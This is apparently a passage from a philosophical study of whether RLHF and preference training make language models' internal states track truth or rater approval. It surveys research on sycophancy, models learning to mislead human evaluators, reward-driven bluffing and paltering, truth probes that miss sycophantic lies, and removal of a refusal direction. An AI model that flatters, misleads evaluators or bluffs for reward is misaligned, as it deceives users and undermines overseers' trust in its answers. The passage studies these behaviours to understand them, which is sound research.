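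## Whether preference optimization rewards truth or approval

The argument that post-training gives a network's states the function of tracking the world relied on judges who rank answers by accuracy alone. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their conclusion to domains where developers emphasized factual accuracy during preference training. Ordinary raters have some mistaken beliefs, work to short deadlines and like answers that agree with them, and a reward model trained on their comparisons often replaces them. Whether preference optimization selects for truth-tracking in practice therefore depends on why raters and reward models prefer some answers to others.

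### Four properties of a rewarded answer

An answer that earns a high reward may have any of four properties:

- it is true;
- the rater believes it;
- the rater likes it;
- the reward model scores it highly.

An answer's truth, a rater's belief in it, a rater's liking for it and a high score from a reward model can each occur without the others. A rater who thinks a bridge opened in 1931 doesn't believe the true answer, 1912. A poet may like hearing that her poem is a masterpiece without believing it. A reward model may give a high score to an answer that raters would reject, especially if the answer is unlike those in the model's training data.

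In reinforcement learning with a reward model, the update depends only on the score, so two answers with equal scores get equal reinforcement even if only one is true. A state may still have a function other than raising the score, just as a rat's learned habits can be about something other than its own reward signals. An answer scores high because of its other properties, and someone applying a theory of function can ask which ones.

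According to selected-effect theories, a trait's function is the effect that caused it to be selected. A silent heart that pumped would have served our ancestors just as well, so making a noise isn't a heart's function. The equivalent test for an answer is to change one property, keep the others the same and see whether the reward changes. If answers were true exactly when raters believed them, the rewards couldn't show which property mattered, so the evidence has to come from cases where truth and belief conflict.

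### A hundred comparisons

Suppose a rater compares 100 pairs of answers, each with one true answer and one false one. Before reading them, she believed the true answer in 90 pairs and the false one in 10. She chooses the true answer in 81 of those 90 pairs. The table shows three possible results for the other 10.

| What influences her choice | True answer chosen, 90 agreements | True answer chosen, 10 conflicts | Total | Weight of truth, $a$ | Weight of belief, $b$ |
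|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only belief | 81 | 1 | 82 | 0 | 2.20 |
| Both equally | 81 | 5 | 86 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Only truth | 81 | 9 | 90 | 2.20 | 0 |

The weights come from a simple version of the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(\text{she chooses the true answer}) = \begin{cases} \sigma(a+b) & \text{if she believed it beforehand} \\ \sigma(a-b) & \text{if she believed the false answer} \end{cases}$$

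The 90 agreements determine only the sum of the weights, about 2.20, so the 10 conflicts are needed to find the difference between them and show which property matters. A developer who saw only that the true answer won 82 times in 100 might conclude that the rater rewards truth, even if truth had no influence of its own. Researchers also need to seek out conflicts because ten are very few. If both properties mattered equally, the true answer would still win three or fewer of the ten about 17% of the time.

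Truth can outweigh a rater's earlier belief only if something changes her mind, such as a good argument or a document. If she relies on memory, the facts can hardly affect her choice except through what she already believes. This situation best fits the claim in *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* that fine-tuning redirects content towards human beliefs. The table also leaves out how much the rater liked each answer. If the false answers in the 10 conflicts were also more flattering, the weight attributed to belief might really be due to flattery.

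Raters' errors can shape a network only if it can predict them. If a rater misremembers ten dates at random, nothing in the question indicates which ones, so on average the network can't get higher ratings than it would by always giving the true answer. But if the ten errors are popular misconceptions, the network can learn them from its training text and get higher ratings by repeating them.

### What raters prefer

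*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear rather than what is accurate. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset whose raters chose the more helpful answer. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. They then used a statistical model to estimate a weight for each feature, much as in the invented example.

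Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, but truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points. The truthfulness labels came from GPT-4's judgment, not from checking the facts. The HH-RLHF raters were also asked to choose as if they had written the requests themselves, so they may have preferred an answer that matched the user's beliefs because they believed it, liked it, or both.

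These results count against the most extreme view of preference training, that it is "a reward landscape where truth carries no gradient" (DeVilling, 2025, *The Polite Liar*). The reward has no separate term for truth, but if true answers win more often than otherwise similar false ones, the average update still favours them.

Sharma and colleagues also created conflicts deliberately, by collecting 266 misconceptions and comparing answers that endorsed them with answers that corrected them. To make the endorsements persuasive, they used a preference model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts. The preference model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot of the time, scored the endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time, partly because the bare corrections gave no explanation. When the correction explained the mistake, the model usually scored it higher, but for the hardest misconceptions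 it still scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time.

Crowdworkers without internet access also usually preferred the explained corrections, though less reliably for harder misconceptions. Their errors probably reflect what they came to believe rather than flattery, since the answers were not agreeing with any view the workers had expressed.

The same preference model favoured sycophantic answers less often when the researchers placed a request for truthful answers before each conversation. This suggests that it could tell true answers from false ones better than its usual scores indicated.

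Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated warranted from unwarranted agreement in three datasets. These were HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two models' answers, and Community Alignment, which collects choices from annotators in five countries. An automated grader judged whether each user's claim was valid and how much each answer agreed with it. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

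| Users' claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested factual claims | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

When a user's claim is valid, agreeing with it is also truthful, as in the 90 agreements of the invented example. For invalid claims, Chatbot Arena's voters strongly preferred agreement, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred resistance. Whether human preferences favor truth or approval therefore differs between datasets. The invalid claims in the table are about morals and relationships, and are harder to judge than a claim about the date of a bridge. But the preference for agreement was also stronger when users seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, which suggests that it partly reflects what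 people like to hear.

Developers can also use a language model as the rater, so a high score need not reflect what any person believes or likes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading criteria for 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained small Llama models, some with criteria that emphasized a value and others with criteria that emphasized its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the rate of unwarranted agreement was 39.9% in the first group and 36.9% in the second, and it was higher in the first group for all 20 values. The researchers had picked these values because judges that applied them tended to favour sycophancy, and 20 randomly chosen values produced differences in both directions.

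### Does preference training make models more sycophantic?

Preference optimization often does not increase sycophancy, although it might be expected to if raters reward agreement. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of training. Their three benchmarks measured whether a model gives up correct answers under pressure, sides with users' stated opinions, and protects users' self-image. The preference stage raised sycophancy in only 4 of 9 comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four. On average, the models were already about as sycophantic after supervised fine-tuning as in their final versions.

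These results don't show that preference data are neutral. In all three model families, Yang and colleagues found that the preferred answers lay further along a "sycophancy direction" in the network's internal states than the rejected ones did. Selection can also maintain a disposition without strengthening it, and on a modern-history theory, that is enough to give the disposition a function. A flat score could reflect either maintenance or no selection. Raters' approval may also have influenced the earlier fine-tuning stage indirectly, because other models that had already been through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data.

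An increase in sycophancy during a training stage does not show that the stage rewarded it. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose most, from 81.8% to 93.5%, during training on checkable rewards. A prompt can also increase sycophancy without changing any weights. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a question, unwarranted agreement rose by an average of 7 points across 14 models.

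### More convincing without being more correct

Researchers have to measure approval and accuracy separately to find out whether training for approval improves both. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two models with 7 billion weights each. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program, and they earned more for correct judgments.

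| Source of the training reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages: Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages: judgments made without a time limit | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs: passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments. The models became better at defending wrong answers, for example by inventing statistics or giving more consistent arguments. When Wen and colleagues used correctness as the reward, correctness improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often. The difference therefore came from what the reward measured, not from the training algorithm.

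In the second experiment, the language model learned to mislead evaluators even though the people whose judgments trained its reward model had no time limit, so careful raters may not be enough to prevent this. The cause may be the raters' judgments or the reward model's imperfect imitation of them. Wen and colleagues used the evaluators' feedback to study what made the trained model's wrong answers convincing, but that feedback doesn't show which was responsible.

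### Sources, tests and proofs

Giving raters reliable sources brings their beliefs closer to the truth. In the passage experiments, Wen and colleagues based correctness on the judgments of three to five people who had the passage and unlimited time. Such readers make fewer mistakes than someone working from memory, but they still reward what they believe after reading. If a source misprints the year of the bridge, even careful raters will reward answers that repeat the error.

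A factuality reward automates fact-checking. In a typical design, a program splits an answer into claims and compares each with a reference text, such as an encyclopedia. A flattering tone is not rewarded, but repeating an error in the reference is. Because the reward measures agreement with the reference, it can train a model to track the truth only to the extent that the reference is accurate.

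Running code to grade it comes closer to the facts, because the result depends on what the code does and not on anyone's opinion. But tests check only some inputs. Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests because their evaluators usually wrote only a few simple ones. The trained model's wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, even though the model had never seen those tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's full set of tests, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% but usually failed the evaluator's first test.

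A proof checker verifies each step of a formal mathematical proof. A valid proof covers every case of the statement it proves, so there is no such gap between tested and untested inputs. But the checker can't confirm that the formal statement matches what its writer meant. Someone who wanted to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes might mistakenly write "odd numbers" instead of "primes", and the checker would then accept a proof of a much easier statement.

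Whether approval comes from a rater or a checking program, only cases where approval and correctness conflict can show which of the two a network's internal states serve to track. If a program always checks multiplication correctly, the network gains nothing by tracking the program's verdict separately from the arithmetic. But a program that tests code only on small inputs can reward code that fails on larger ones, so training may favour states that track what the tests cover.

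### When guessing pays

Even a checker that never makes a mistake can discourage honesty. Suppose it gives 1 point for the correct year and 0 for a wrong year or "I don't know". If the model's best guess has probability $p$ of being right, guessing scores $p$ points on average and admitting uncertainty scores 0, so guessing is better even at $p = 0.05$. If a wrong year lost 1 point and "I don't know" still scored 0, guessing would average $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ points and would be better only when $p$ was above one half.

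Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models continue to make confident false statements because training and evaluation both reward guessing in this way. They want developers to change how the most influential benchmarks score uncertainty, rather than add new tests for false statements. Running a benchmark after training doesn't change a model's weights, so it can affect a state's function only if developers train the model towards a higher score or use the score to choose between versions. Annotators may add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that reward models inherit their preference for confident answers over hedged ones.

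This complicates the idea that a checkable reward selects for truth. "I don't know" can be a true statement about the model, yet it receives less reward than a guess that is probably false. Training would still favour states that help the model find the most likely year, but it would not favour withholding an answer when the model's internal states indicate that the guess is unreliable.

Rewarding uncertain language doesn't necessarily solve this. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2024) notes that training for honesty can make models express uncertainty more often. But these expressions are useful only if they are more common when the model is likely to be wrong, and rewarding the words alone doesn't ensure that.

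### Whether pleasing people requires knowing the facts

Training could favour truth-tracking states even if approval earns the reward. A model given only the question "What year did the bridge open?" has no information about what the rater believes. If raters are right about 90 bridges in 100, the correct year will usually please them. In the network with three weights, training for approval at first strengthened the truth-tracking state as long as conflicts made up less than about 12% of cases. The table of comparisons has 10%, so the same would happen there.

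Coelho Mollo and Millière's view of helpfulness supports this reply. They point out that an answer is helpful only if it actually assists the user, which depends on the world as well as on language. Ratings measure this best when raters have tried the advice. Someone who rates travel directions without following them can reward only how helpful the directions seem.

If the reply succeeds, an internal state could have the function of tracking the year as a means of winning approval. The state would be inaccurate if it represented the wrong year, even if the rater liked the answer. But the answer could still succeed by the standard of approval, so the reply supports truth-directed functions for some internal states and not for everything the model says.

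The reply is weakest when the prompt reveals what the rater wants. If a user writes that she is sure the bridge opened in 1931, the model can please her by repeating the year, without using anything it has stored about the bridge. Training on many such prompts would favour internal states that track users' stated opinions. Dahlgren Lindström, Coelho Mollo and colleagues raise a further difficulty. Developers use reward models partly to reduce the number of answers that people have to read, which also gives people fewer chances to notice false ones.

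Wen and colleagues' results give the reply only limited support. Training for approval hardly improved correctness, even though the same method improved it when correctness was the reward. The models could have learned more facts, but they gained approval through persuasion instead. Correctness didn't collapse either, so training may still have maintained truth-tracking states that the models already had. The researchers also tried to detect wrong answers from the models' internal states, using a probe that had worked well on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. The probe did little better than chance, but it could have missed a truth-tracking state.

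A more direct test would train two copies of a model to win approval from the same raters. Only the first copy's prompts would include the rater's opinion. If knowing the facts helps win approval mainly when opinions are hidden, internal states that track truth should remain stronger in the second copy.

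## Whether later training overwrites truth-tracking or disconnects it from speech

Suppose a network gives the correct year, 1912, after supervised fine-tuning but answers "1931" after preference optimization. The later training may have overwritten the state that tracked the true year, leaving nothing in the network that marks 1912 as correct. Or it may have disconnected that state, which still tracks the true year but no longer controls the network's answer. The view that different stages fix different contents requires the early state to survive, because that view assigns one content to the early state and another to the mechanism that later reads it.

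### Two links that training can break

In the network with three weights, the internal state is $h = ux$ and the output is $y = wh + va$, where $x$ is the fact and $a$ is what the rater wants to hear. Overwriting brings $u$ close to 0, which breaks the link from the fact to the state. Disconnection brings $w$ close to 0, which breaks the link from the state to the answer. A probe tests the first link, and an intervention tests the second.

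| Test on the later network | After overwriting | After disconnection |
|---|---|---|
| Apply a probe fitted before the later training | Close to guessing | Still separates true from false |
| Push the state towards "true" | Can still change the answer | Changes little |
| Read the answers | False where the reward favours falsehood | The same |
| Briefly retrain the network to tell the truth | It needs the facts again | True answers return, even to questions outside the retraining data |

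The network's ordinary answers can't show whether later training overwrote truth-tracking or disconnected it from speech, and neither a probe nor an intervention is enough alone. A probe fitted before the later training could fail because the state has moved, in which case a new probe would still find it.

The link between the state and the answer can also weaken without breaking. If $u = 1$, $w = 1.5$ and $v = 3$, a false statement that the rater wants to hear gives $y = -1.5 + 3 = 1.5$, so the network answers "yes". Pushing $h$ from −1 to −3 changes the answer to "no". The state still influences the answer, but the rater's wish normally outweighs it. Changing an answer with a strong push therefore doesn't show that the state normally decides it.

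### The truthfulness direction before and after post-training

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, applied both kinds of test to three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the pretrained base model, a version with only supervised fine-tuning, and Meta's Instruct version, which had full post-training. They used Mistral-7B as a check. The statements were short and unambiguous, such as "The city of Kozhikode is in India."

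To find a truthfulness direction $t$, they subtracted the average internal state for false statements from the average for true ones:

$$t = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{true}}|}\sum_{s \in D_{\text{true}}} h(s) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{false}}|}\sum_{s \in D_{\text{false}}} h(s)$$

Here $h(s)$ is the list of activations at the last token of statement $s$, taken from the twelfth layer in Llama. The probe classifies a new statement by how far its state lies along $t$. Du and colleagues intervened by adding $t$ to the network's states or subtracting it, and checked whether the network's output for a statement flipped between "TRUE" and "FALSE".

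They scored each intervention by the fraction of the possible change it achieved. Let $P$ be the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" for a set of false statements, and $\tilde{P}$ the same quantity after the intervention. The effect is $(\tilde{P} - P)/(1 - P)$. If an intervention moves the difference from −0.8 to 0.6, the effect is 1.4/1.8, or about 0.78. For true statements, the target is −1 instead of 1.

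The table compares two directions applied to the Instruct model, the base model's and the Instruct model's own. Du and colleagues fitted each direction on the five sets of statements they weren't testing.

| Statements | Accuracy, own probe | Accuracy, base probe | Effect, own direction | Effect, base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
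| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Classes of animals | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Scientific facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base probe's accuracy was within 3.8 percentage points of the native probe's, and it was higher on half of the sets. The largest gap in Mistral was 4.7 points, with the base probe more accurate. Du and colleagues left the fine-tuned version of Mistral out of the comparison because it did no better than guessing on these statements. The effects of the two directions differed by at most 0.04 in Llama and 0.02 in Mistral.

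In a third experiment, Du and colleagues used patching, which copies individual states from one run of a network to another. One pair of statements was "The city of Paris is in France", which is true, and "The city of Seattle is in France", which is false. Copying a state from the true run into the false one moves the verdict towards "TRUE" if that state carries the relevant knowledge. The states that affected the verdict were in nearly the same places in all versions of Llama. When Du and colleagues patched between models, states from the base model almost always worked in the later models, but states from the later models often failed in the base model. They conclude that post-training kept the old representations of knowledge usable and also developed new ones. In terms of producers and users, the later network's users can still read the old producer's states, but the old users can't read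 all of the new producer's states.

Post-training changed the direction that controls refusal far more than the one that separates true statements from false ones. Du and colleagues computed the refusal direction in the same way, by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. The Instruct model refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction reduced this to 1%, but removing the base model's reduced it only to 95%. Adding its own direction made it refuse every harmless request, while adding the base model's made it refuse 8%.

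For plain statements, then, both links survived post-training. But the prompts in the intervention experiments contained four examples of statements labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE", and no prompt included someone who wanted a particular answer. If post-training disconnects truth from speech only when truth and approval conflict, these tests wouldn't detect it.

### Claims that depend less on the facts

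Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, created that conflict in an imaginary shop. The model advises a customer who wants a product with a particular feature. Its prompt states that the cheapest product has the feature, states that it doesn't, or leaves this out. The customer sees only the price. The researchers compared Llama-3-8B before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded immediate user satisfaction, and recorded how often it claimed that the product had the feature.

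| What the prompt says | Claims that the feature is present, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The association between the facts and the claims, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), fell from 0.575 to 0.269.

To find out whether the model had lost track of the facts, Liang and colleagues also asked it multiple-choice questions about the products. They took the probability it gave to an answer as its internal belief $p$. Their Bullshit Index measures how little the model's claims depend on these beliefs. They borrow the word from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced without regard to truth:

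$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

Here $\mu_1$ is the model's average belief in the statements it asserts, $\mu_0$ is its average belief in those it denies, $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of its beliefs, and $q$ is the share of statements it asserts. Suppose its beliefs in four statements are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, $r$ is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it asserts the first and last and denies the other two, $r$ is 0 and the index is 1. A model that consistently lies, denying the first two and asserting the others, also has an index of 0.01, because its claims still depend on its beliefs.

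Training raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than confused about it, which means its truth-tracking was disconnected from its speech more than overwritten. Their results on paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, also suggest disconnection. Paltering became much more common after training, and its estimated harm to customers' decisions nearly doubled. A speaker usually has to distinguish true statements from false ones to mislead someone with the true ones, though a model with a product table in its prompt might only be copying the attractive rows.

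The evidence for disconnection is still indirect, because Liang and colleagues measured the model's belief through another output, its answers to multiple-choice questions. Those answers differed from its sales talk, but the researchers did not use a probe or an intervention to locate an internal state behind either. The facts were also in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show what happened to facts stored during pretraining.

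The index can also rise while claims still depend on beliefs. If the model in the invented example asserted everything except the statement it believed least, $r$ would be about 0.65 and the index 0.35, although its claims would still depend entirely on its beliefs. It would just need less confidence to make a claim. After training, Liang and colleagues' model still claimed the feature more often when the product had it than when it didn't, so the facts influenced what it said even though the customer's wishes outweighed them.

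Disconnection has a precedent in a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues of how DPO makes a model less toxic. According to Du and colleagues, training left the vectors that promote toxic text in place, and the model learned offsets, spread across the network, that bypass them. The result concerns toxicity rather than truth, but it shows that preference optimization can change what a model says without removing the earlier cause of its behaviour.

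### Sycophantic answers and bluffs

A probe can also test directly whether what a model says under pressure differs from what it internally represents as true. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) asked models science and mathematics questions without context, then repeated each question with a biography of a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. If a model abandoned its original answer for the user's, they counted the new answer as a sycophantic lie.

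Probes fitted on ordinary true and false statements scored 0.74 at identifying sycophantic lies in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the chat versions, which had gone through post-training, they scored only 0.62 and 0.59 respectively. A probe fitted on all kinds of truth and lying together still did well in the chat version of Llama-70B, so that model's states did distinguish sycophantic lies from honest answers. Post-training had changed how this distinction aligned with the one between ordinary truths and falsehoods.

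This qualifies Du and colleagues' result but doesn't contradict it, because the direction for plain statements can stay the same while post-training moves sycophantic answers relative to it. Someone who monitored a chat model with a probe for the truth of plain statements would miss many of its sycophantic lies, and might wrongly conclude that the model no longer represented them as false.

Ying and colleagues also changed the model's internal states directly. Pushing them along a direction specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers, but pushing them along the direction common to all kinds made it perform slightly worse. The common direction may therefore track truth without helping the model produce true answers. To show that post-training disconnected this direction from the model's answers, they would have to find that it helped the base model answer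 correctly.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) provide the clearest evidence that a truth-tracking state can survive dishonest training, in *Honesty Is a Race*. They gave a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model logic puzzles about whether a goal follows from a set of facts and rules. The model could answer "derivable" and give a proof, or answer "underivable" and list everything that does follow. A valid proof earned 1 point, and a valid list earned $r$ points. But "derivable" earned $b$ points even without a valid proof, so the model could always earn $b$ points by bluffing when the goal wasn't derivable.

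Before reinforcement learning, 77% of the model's lists for the easier puzzles were valid, so with $r = 1$ and $b = 0.7$, an honest answer earned 0.77 points on average and a bluff earned 0.7. With $b = 0.8$, bluffing earned more. Across all the tasks, no run in which honesty earned more at the start ended in collapse. A run counted as a collapse if the model ended up giving honest verdicts in at most 20% of the cases where bluffing was possible. Where honesty did collapse on the easier puzzles, a probe fitted before reinforcement learning could still detect from the model's states whether the goal was derivable.

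This is the probe result we would expect if training had disconnected truth-tracking from speech. But the model still earned more for a valid proof than for a bluff, so training continued to reward working out what followed from the facts. A probe might use that computation to detect whether the goal was derivable, even if no part of the network used the information as such. The runs were also short, with the longest comparisons lasting 160 steps, so they are weak evidence about what far longer reinforcement learning does to a large model.

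### Facts implanted by later training

Later training can also change which statements a network represents as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. One was that bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. For each fact, they generated 40,000 documents that took it for granted, including news articles and textbook passages, and mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They then fine-tuned the model on this mixture with the next-token loss.

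The model used the new temperature when it wrote software for an oven or estimated a bakery's maintenance costs. It mostly kept to implanted claims when another model argued against them, or when a prompt included a warning that its recent training had contained something false. Claims that contradicted basic science, such as a false law of gravity, were much less stable.

Slocum and colleagues also fitted standard truth probes on general knowledge and applied them to the implanted facts. Except for the most absurd claims, the probes usually classified the implanted statement as true and the original statement as false. By this measure, later training had overwritten the network's representation of each such fact, while the probe's direction still separated other truths from falsehoods. A network could likewise keep its general truthfulness direction after preference optimization but come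 to represent "1931" as the true year for one bridge.

A flipped probe isn't conclusive. The standard probes also flipped when Slocum and colleagues merely put a persuasive text in the prompt, which changes no weights, and the model often abandoned those claims under questioning. They therefore ran a stricter test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, implanting 20 false facts and 20 true ones. They fitted probes on these and on facts they hadn't implanted, holding out one fact at a time for testing. The probes recognized most of the implanted falsehoods but failed on the most plausible ones, including every false claim about events after the model's original training data ended.

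Even a probe that succeeds in this test may be detecting wording rather than disbelief, because the synthetic documents contained more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do. The results show that later next-token training on thousands of consistent documents can overwrite truth-tracking for some facts. Preference optimization, which trains on comparisons between answers, may have a weaker effect on stored facts.

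### Reversion towards pretraining

If post-training mostly disconnects earlier states from speech, a little further training might reconnect them. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, report that fine-tuned models return easily to their earlier behaviour, a tendency they call elasticity. They saved three versions of each model during supervised fine-tuning. Training later versions on earlier versions' answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though some of the differences were tiny.

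In another experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe answers became unsafe faster at first, and then the change slowed. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

Ji and colleagues attribute this to dataset size. Under their assumptions, a small amount of further training worsens a model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining text is 1,000 times as large as the fine-tuning data, the fit to the fine-tuning data worsens about 1,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining text. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) adds that training examples cause the most reversion when their answers are furthest from what the aligned model would predict.

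The pull may not be towards pretraining in particular. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a "rebound force" that depends only on the model's current outputs. In the simplest case, it is

$$F = -\pi^{+}\sum_i (\tilde{\pi}_i^{+})^2 + \pi^{-}\sum_j (\tilde{\pi}_j^{-})^2$$

where $\pi^{+}$ is the probability of an aligned answer, $\pi^{-}$ is the probability of any other answer, and the terms with a tilde are the probabilities of individual tokens within each group. Suppose a model gives an aligned answer 90% of the time, always choosing between two equally likely tokens, and spreads its other answers evenly over ten. Then $F$ is −0.45 + 0.01, or −0.44, which favours a move away from alignment. If the aligned answers were also spread over ten tokens, $F$ would be only −0.08. A strongly misaligned model feels the same pull in the other direction, so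 a model may revert because its training was narrow, whatever came before.

Huang and colleagues also found that after other fine-tuning had weakened models' safe behaviour, the models relearned it faster than they had first learned it. So post-training, like pretraining, can leave a trace that doesn't show in the model's current answers.

These experiments measured losses and behaviour, not truth-tracking states. A similar test for truth would be to retrain the approval-trained network to give the correct years for a few hundred bridges, then ask it about bridges outside that set. If the network gave the correct years for those too, it must have kept them, and preference optimization had only stopped it from using them.

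### What the probes might be tracking

All the probe results depend on the assumption that the probes track truth. Levinstein and Herrmann had argued by 2024 that methods of this kind can fail to identify a model's beliefs accurately. The reversals that Lampinen and colleagues found within single conversations raise the same doubt.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) explains that when researchers fit a probe only where the model should answer truthfully, they can't tell from that data whether it detects the true answer or the prescribed answer, because the two are always the same. When the task prescribes a false answer, the labels are exact opposites, so a probe that scores 0.2 as a detector of truth must score 0.8 as a detector of the prescribed answer. The true answer was still linearly recoverable from the model's states where these probes reversed, so a reversal alone does not show that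 training overwrote it. The paper claims only that the information is decodable, which does not show that the model believes or uses it.

The simple statements in Du and colleagues' tests have a similar weakness. Web pages and raters are presumably both right about which country a city is in, so the direction that survived post-training might track what most text says rather than what is true. Slocum and colleagues' results don't settle this either, because training on thousands of false documents would change a state that tracks text and would also introduce errors into one that tracks the world.

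Results from short statements may not carry over to longer reasoning. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) found that a single linear probe identified truth along chains of reasoning with only about 55% accuracy, and concluded that truth becomes linearly readable only after researchers separate different patterns of reasoning. Du and colleagues' truth experiments used only models with 7 or 8 billion weights, so the similarity they found may not hold in larger models or after heavier post-training.

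### From a surviving state to a surviving function

If a state tracks truth after preference optimization but no answer depends on it any more, it is in the same position as a state for bridges during training on code. If training once selected it for tracking truth, it keeps that function permanently on the literal reading of Millikan and Neander. On Griffiths's theory, it keeps the function until a useless state would have decayed, and on Schwartz's, only while it has been useful recently. On Godfrey-Smith's account, the support for the function fades gradually, and Buller and Garson set no time limit. A probe would give the same reading in every case, so applying any of these theories requires further evidence.

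| Theory | What researchers would need to find out |
|---|---|
| Any past selection (Millikan and Neander, read literally) | Why earlier training built the state |
| Buller | Whether tracking truth helped to keep the state in place |
| Godfrey-Smith | How long ago training last favoured the state for tracking truth |
| Griffiths | How fast unused states decay during later training |
| Schwartz | Whether recent outputs depended on the state |
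| Garson | Whether training retained the state because it tracked truth |

Theories of content also disagree about whether a state keeps its content once it is disconnected from speech. Millikan bases a state's content on the systems that use it. She could say that the state keeps its old content because past users needed it to match the facts, but only if that history still counts. Neander bases content on what the system producing the state has the function of responding to, so a missing user matters less. For Shea, a state's content has to help explain how the system performs its tasks. If the state plays no part in any task, its correlation with the facts can't help explain the network's success.

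However, most of the states in these experiments were still used to some extent. The direction in Du and colleagues' Instruct model still controlled "TRUE" and "FALSE" verdicts. If post-training also rewarded accurate answers to plain questions, it may have maintained the direction because it tracked truth, even while other rewards favoured flattery. On a modern-history theory, the direction would then have the recent function of tracking truth, and the flattering answers would come from elsewhere in the network.

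A correlation can also survive for reasons other than the state's function. Later training may have left the state unchanged, or the correlation may be a by-product of something else that training rewarded, as it could be in the logic puzzles. An overwritten state might also lose the correlation but keep its function and fail to perform it, as a damaged pineal gland does. On the literal reading of Millikan's and Neander's definitions, overwriting would then produce error without changing the content. The success or failure of a probe after preference optimization therefore can't establish or refute the pretraining view.

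Researchers could damage the truthfulness direction to test whether post-training actively maintains it or merely leaves it intact. At the start of post-training, they would weaken the weights that produce the direction, then train one copy of the network with the usual rewards and another with random ones. If the direction recovered only under the usual rewards, those rewards were maintaining it. If it stayed weak in both copies but survived ordinary post-training when undamaged, then post-training had left it in place without selecting for it.
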